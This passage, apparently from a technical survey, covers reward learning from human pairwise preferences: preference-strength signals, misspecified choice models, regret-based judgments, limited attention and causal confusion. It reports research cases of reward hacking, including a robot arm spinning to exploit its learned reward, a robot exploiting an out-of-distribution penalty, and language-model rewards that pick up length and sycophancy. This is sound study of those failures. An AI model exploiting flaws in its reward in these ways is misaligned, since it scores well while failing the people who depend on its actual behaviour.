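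Strength data don't remove the ambiguities from a disconnected graph. Every score is still a difference between two compared items, so adding the same offset to all the responses to one prompt changes nothing. We can learn from the rankings that a gap for one prompt is larger than a gap for another, but not which prompt has the better responses. Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly find the same identifiability as for the Bradley–Terry model, though the estimate needs less data.

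In tests with artificial preferences and response times, ResponseRank matched the full-data performance of the ordinary loss with 61% to 83% of the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, averaging over 30 runs:

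| Indication of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary comparison loss) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Using agreement among annotators raised the score by three points, but it requires several people to judge each pair. The extra votes alone don't explain the gain. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the same agreement scores as target probabilities in the ordinary loss, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The 0.6-point gain from the annotators' own labels was not significant either.

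Response time, the easiest signal to collect, did no better than a random order. In theory, it should be most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice, which is when votes have the least Fisher information. In MultiPref, however, response time barely correlated with agreement (−0.08 within annotators). The annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have hidden any relationship between response speed and strength of preference.

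Kaufmann and colleagues also trained agents on the learned rewards in three simulated robot tasks and a driving task, using differences in true return to measure preference strength. Without added noise, final returns were higher than with the ordinary loss in three of the four tasks and lower on Walker2d. With only five runs per setting, many differences were within the margin of error. The experiments therefore give only weak evidence that even perfect information about preference strength leads to better policies.

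## When the model of human choice is wrong

Gradient descent on the comparison loss returns a reward whether or not people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If they don't, the reward may still predict most of their answers, so the engineer may not notice that it represents something other than what the model assumes.

### What the fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming a hidden reward. Each record holds a prompt $s$, a winning response and a losing one. If $P(s,y,y')$ is the probability of a record in which $y$ beats $y'$, then $y$ wins this share of its contests with $y'$:

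$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid s) = \frac{P(s,y,y')}{P(s,y,y') + P(s,y',y)}.$$

They call $\omega$ the conditional preference distribution. It is well defined however people made their choices.

Some Bradley–Terry reward reproduces $\omega$ exactly if and only if there is a positive function $h$ with

$$\frac{P(s,y,y')}{P(s,y',y)} = \frac{h(s,y)}{h(s,y')}$$

for every pair that people compare. The reward is then $\log h$. The two-action example has only one such ratio, so a reward always fits. With three or more actions, the log-odds around every closed loop have to add up to zero, and real answers can break that rule.

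If winners and losers are drawn independently from separate sources, some reward is guaranteed to fit. Each response's reward is the logarithm of how many times more common it is among winners than among losers. If a makes up 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers, its reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking real data for this independence, and they would suspect the Bradley–Terry model if, for example, someone had produced each winner by editing the loser. But their theorem shows only that independence is sufficient. If people always compare a with b and choose a 98.2% of the time, the winner completely determines the loser, yet a reward gap of 4 fits perfectly, so the independence check would raise a false alarm that checking the loops avoids.

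Their main result describes what the fit converges to with unlimited data. Up to a constant factor on the second term, the loss is

$$L(r) = C + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(s,y) - r(s,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where the divergence is between two yes-or-no probabilities and $C$ doesn't depend on the reward. If some reward reproduces $\omega$, the fit finds it. Otherwise it finds the compromise with the smallest average divergence, and the average weights each pair by how often people compare it.

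This weighting doesn't affect the best fit when the model is correct, which is why the alternating procedure can work. But if the model is wrong, the best fit depends on the mixture of pairs, and therefore on the policy that supplied them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example that shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true rewards of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0. People prefer a to b and a to c with log-odds of 0.4 each, and b to c with log-odds of 2. Most people choose the option with the higher reward in every pair, but the log-odds for a over b and b over c add up to 2.4, instead of the 0.4 for a over c.

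If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for a, 1.11 for b and 0 for c, so the best action, a, comes second. The fitted reward for b is higher because b beats c so often, while a beats c only 60% of the time. If the pairs come from the soft-optimal agent at $\tau = 1$ and the engineer keeps refitting, the rewards settle at about 1.06, 0.90 and 0, and a correctly comes first. The agent seldom picks c, so the misleading comparisons between b and c have less weight in the fit. The correct ranking is luck, since in another example the agent could just as well favour the misleading pairs.

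More data doesn't correct a wrong model of human choice. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model and on altered answers that did not follow it but had the same best-fitting reward. With 131,072 comparisons, both fits came close to that reward, but the average error in the predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

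### Summed reward or regret

People may also judge clips by something other than the reward collected in them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret, which measures how far a clip departs from optimal behaviour. With $V^*$ and $Q^*$ as the optimal values without an entropy bonus, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

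The two models of preference are then

$$P_{\text{sum}}(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \sigma\big(R(\zeta_1) - R(\zeta_2)\big), \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\zeta_2) - \text{regret}(\zeta_1)\big).$$

Without randomness or discounting, the intermediate values cancel, and the regret of a clip that ends in state $s_n$ is $V^*(s_0) - R(\zeta) - V^*(s_n)$. Regret therefore depends on how good the starting and final states are.

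Suppose a robot gets a reward of $-1$ for every step until it reaches a goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of $-2$, so the first model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, because in the second clip the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. The regret model predicts that 98.2% of people prefer the first clip, which seems much closer to what people would say.

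The formulas agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes. Short clips rarely meet these conditions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore simulates judgments of whole trajectories, and accepts that this makes it harder to tell which steps led to the preference. Assmus and colleagues take a middle position. Their judges count the value of the final state and action but don't subtract the value of the starting state.

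Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons of all clips of a given length determine the set of optimal policies. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only clips made entirely of optimal actions achieve it, so the top-ranked clips show every optimal action. The proof holds even if people never make mistakes and the engineer doesn't know the discount factor.

Summed reward can lack this property if people never make mistakes or if the agent can end the task early. Comparisons of single steps also give no information about the discount factor.

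If people judge by regret, a single comparison between a clip of a gamble and a clip of a safe action shows whether the gamble is worthwhile. Suppose the safe action gives 0 and the risky one gives either $-10$ or a prize, with equal probability. If the prize is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, and people who judge by regret prefer a clip of it to the safe clip even when the gamble loses. If the prize is 9, the risky action is worth $-0.5$ on average, and they prefer the safe clip even when the gamble wins. Many people would surely prefer the winning clip in both cases, so the theorem's advantage depends on people judging the decision and ignoring luck.

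Knox and colleagues also tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, in a task without chance. The subjects learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards explained as dollar amounts, and then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. Each model got one adjustable scale for the reward, and its loss on held-out answers was as follows:

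| Model | Loss per answer |
|---|---|
| Even split for every pair | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits only slightly better. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds roughly to giving each actual answer a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Both models leave most of the variation in the answers unexplained. Pairs with the same gap in summed reward give more direct evidence against the summed-reward model. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

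The researchers then learned rewards from the answers and trained a policy on each learned reward. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving when those pairs were left out. The result is convincing for this grid, where subjects knew the rewards, but it doesn't show that people judge essays or robot movements by regret.

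### An advantage fitted as a reward

Most engineers still fit summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what they get if people actually judge by regret. The log-odds of a preference are then a difference of summed advantages:

$$\sum_{t \in \zeta_1} A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in \zeta_2} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

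This has exactly the form of the usual model, with $A^*$ in place of the reward, so an engineer who fits the usual model learns the optimal advantage and mistakes it for a reward. No test on the comparisons can reveal the mistake, because the model fits perfectly and the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

Training with the optimal advantage function $A^*$ as the reward can still give the right behaviour. In every state, optimal actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage. The agent can therefore get a total reward of at most zero, which it achieves by always taking an optimal action, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. Equivalently, $A^*$ is the true reward plus potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, averaged over the next state.

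The shaping also speeds up learning, because the immediate reward already contains the long-term consequences of an action. In simulations, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward. But an engineer who knows that the learned function is an advantage can skip further reinforcement learning and have the agent pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

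Using the learned values as rewards causes trouble when their zero point is wrong. Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine a constant added to every step's value, so the largest value in a state may not be zero. In the robot's task, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, bumping into a wall has $-1$ and a step away has $-2$. Suppose that three quarters of the recorded steps went away from the goal and the rest went towards it. The average is $-1.5$, so rescaling the values to a mean of zero adds 1.5 to each. The robot now earns 0.5 each time it bumps into a wall, and without discounting it can collect an unlimited total by never reaching the goal. Picking the highest-valued action in each state would still take it there, because adding a constant doesn't change which action is highest.

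Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated judges who answered by regret. They compared training an agent on the learned values with acting on those values directly, and predicted that the better method would depend on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. The trained agent keeps going if a loop is positive and heads for an end if all loops are negative. The two methods gave different returns in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward, moved the largest values closer to zero but not all the way. The mistake was often harmless in these tests, though the learning algorithm was given no information about whether ending the task was good.

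Knox and colleagues argue that the same reading applies to language models. Engineers fit a reward to single responses in a conversation and then usually train the model as if each response were the whole task. If raters judge only the immediate reward, this training ignores the effect of a response on the rest of the conversation. If they judge by regret, the learned score already includes that effect, and picking the highest-scoring response is correct. Knox and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't test how raters judge conversations.

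### Limited attention

Regret assumes that people notice what matters in a clip. Xing studies what happens if they sometimes don't. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap that a person would report after careful thought. The log-odds of the actual answer are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta, \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\beta$ measures attention and can differ from pair to pair. The default $\eta$ is a tendency to choose one option regardless of its merit, perhaps because it comes first on the screen or has a familiar format. Xing motivates the formula with an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it, but the theory leads to exactly this formula only under special conditions.

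Equal attention to every pair would only rescale the reward. The result in the three-action example came from unequal attention, with $\beta$ equal to 0.4 for a against b, 0.2 for a against c and 2 for b against c. This could happen if a is a long technical answer that people find hard to judge, while b and c are short.

Comparison probabilities reveal only the sum $\eta + \beta\Delta$. If 73.1% of people prefer a to b, the log-odds are 1, and all of these explanations fit:

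| Reward gap $\Delta$ | Attention $\beta$ | Default $\eta$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, b is better, and people choose a only out of habit. More votes on the pair make the estimate of the log-odds more precise but can't distinguish the rows. Xing proves that the same problem arises with any number of pairs, because some set of defaults explains the data for any proposed rewards and attention multipliers.

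Low attention also makes each vote less informative. With no default and $\beta$ known, the Fisher information about the gap is $\beta^2 q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of choosing the first option. If votes split evenly, the options may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few people spot. If the gap is either 4 or $-4$ and $\beta = 0.05$, finding its sign with at most a 5% chance of error takes more than 80 votes, according to Xing's lower bound. The bound falls to a single vote at $\beta = 1$.

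Restricting the choice model can separate the three quantities. If there are no defaults and every pair gets some attention, the majority choice in each pair gives the sign of the gap. Counting majorities therefore recovers the right ranking in the three-action example, even though the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't. If attention is also equal across pairs, the log-odds give the gaps up to a scale. An engineer can measure a default that depends only on screen position by showing each pair in both orders, since swapping the options reverses the sign of $\eta$ relative to $\beta\Delta$. A default that favours familiar formats stays with the response when the order changes, so swapping doesn't reveal it. The Bradley–Terry model can fit such a default perfectly, as part of the reward.

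One could measure $\beta$ directly using pairs whose true gap is known. Xing reanalysed such an experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The slope of people's log-odds against the true gap ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Response times contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while single answers contained only 0.0001 bits. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

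These measurements may work less well for judgments of text, since response times didn't improve Kaufmann and colleagues' reward models. Helping people notice more, for example by giving them better tools for checking an answer, would raise $\beta$ itself.

Xing also looked for broken loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' responses. After filtering, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance ($p = 0.008$). This rejects the hypothesis that each model has a single score, although the best scores lose only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to $p = 0.06$. The votes also mix many people and prompts, which can break loops even if everyone is fully attentive.

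### Accurate rewards and poor policies

A learned reward can fail even when the model of choice is right and the reward predicts new comparisons well. This happened with the feeding and scratching robots in the 2022 experiments by Tien and colleagues, who call the problem causal confusion because the reward relies on features that merely accompany good behaviour. Their third robot, an arm that should reach for a target, learned to fold up and spin. Arm speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the recordings, and the spinning arm reached speeds far outside the recorded range. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a robot trained on the true reward. The true reward gave the spinning robot $-42.7$ and the other robot $-5.6$.

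The judges in these experiments were programs. When their answers were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, the resulting policies were worse than those trained from error-free answers, although the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons was at least as high. One set of reward models with 99.5% accuracy trained worse policies than another with 98.5%. Yang and colleagues' BeamRider result, where the less accurate reward trained the better agent, also suggests that accuracy is a weak predictor of policy quality.

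The policy gradient explains why training finds such errors. Write the learned reward as $\hat r = r + e$, where $e$ is the error. Expected return is linear in the reward, so

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\hat r} = \nabla_\theta J_r + \nabla_\theta J_e.$$

Each update increases the error the agent collects as readily as it increases the true reward. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, and the learned reward ranks 999 of them correctly, with values between 0 and 1. The last action is truly worth $-10$, but its learned reward is 10. Only 0.2% of random pairs include this action, so the learned reward ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. The soft-optimal agent at $\tau = 1$ still picks the bad action at least 89% of the time. A test set can miss this problem because it measures the average error over the recordings, while training moves the agent toward the largest overestimate it can reach.

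Missing information has a similar effect. When the feeding robot's reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving the distribution of the recordings, but performance got worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty. This doesn't rule out other penalties, such as the usual one for language models.

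Pukdee and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call connectivity. For two candidate rewards, they average the squared difference between the reward gaps each assigns to the compared pairs. They then divide this average by the variance of the difference between the two rewards over the responses that matter later. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. For the feeding robot, it is close to zero if the later behaviour includes moving behind the patient's head, where signed and absolute distance differ.

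Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four language datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Two datasets about safety had low connectivity to UltraFeedback and led to accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had the highest connectivity and led to 78.4%, but UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82.2%, which they attribute to larger reward gaps. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule. To calculate connectivity for an agent, the engineer would also need to know in advance how training will change the agent's behavior.

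*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tries to keep the misleading features out of the reward. It asks people to give a reason with each preference, and trains the reward to rely on the features mentioned in the reason. It reports significantly less causal confusion than earlier methods. In the feeding data, a reason such as "it spilled less food" points to a feature that the labels alone might not single out.

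For language models, the features most often suspected of wrongly influencing the reward are length, style and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty meant to stop the reward from depending on such features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation of a response into a part that should affect the reward and a part that shouldn't. Both approaches require someone to decide which features are irrelevant, and this can vary between responses. Length is irrelevant when the extra sentences are repetition, for example, but matters when they contain a needed warning.

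### New dynamics

A learned reward can also work well on the kind of data it was trained on and fail on other data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to pick the odd item out of five, using examples in which four items belonged to one category, such as fruit. The model apparently learned to pick whatever was not a fruit. On other categories, its accuracy was often about 20%, no better than guessing.

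The optimal advantage is a shaped reward, and shaping that is harmless under the original transition probabilities can cause errors when those probabilities change. Suppose a robot receives a reward of $-1$ per step and starts in front of two doors. The left door leads to a short hall, with one more step to the goal, and the right door leads to a long hall, with three more. The optimal advantage is 0 for the left door and $-2$ for the right. Inside the halls the robot can only go forward, so the advantage there is always 0.

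In a second building the halls are swapped. A robot retrained on the true reward takes the right door, for a return of $-2$. If it is retrained with the old advantage as its reward, going left still totals 0 and going right $-2$, so it goes left and needs four steps. The advantage was correct in the first building because it included the lengths of that building's halls.

Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to changed dynamics as a reason to learn an actual reward under the regret model, but the regret model alone doesn't provide it. If $A^*$ is used as the reward, the optimal advantage is again $A^*$, so this reward predicts exactly the same regret-based preferences as the true one. The comparisons determine how much each action loses, but not the potential shaping. In the delivery task, the reward was a weighted sum of features such as road surfaces and coins. This kind of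 restriction can rule out the misleading alternatives if the engineer has chosen the right features.

Comparisons from both buildings can remove the ambiguity in the example without such a restriction. Going left is better by 2 in the first building, and going right is better by 2 in the second. One advantage function can't fit both differences, but one reward can if the engineer calculates regret with each building's own layout. The differences then imply that the two doors have equal rewards and that the short hall is worth 2 more than the long one, which is enough to choose the better door in either building.
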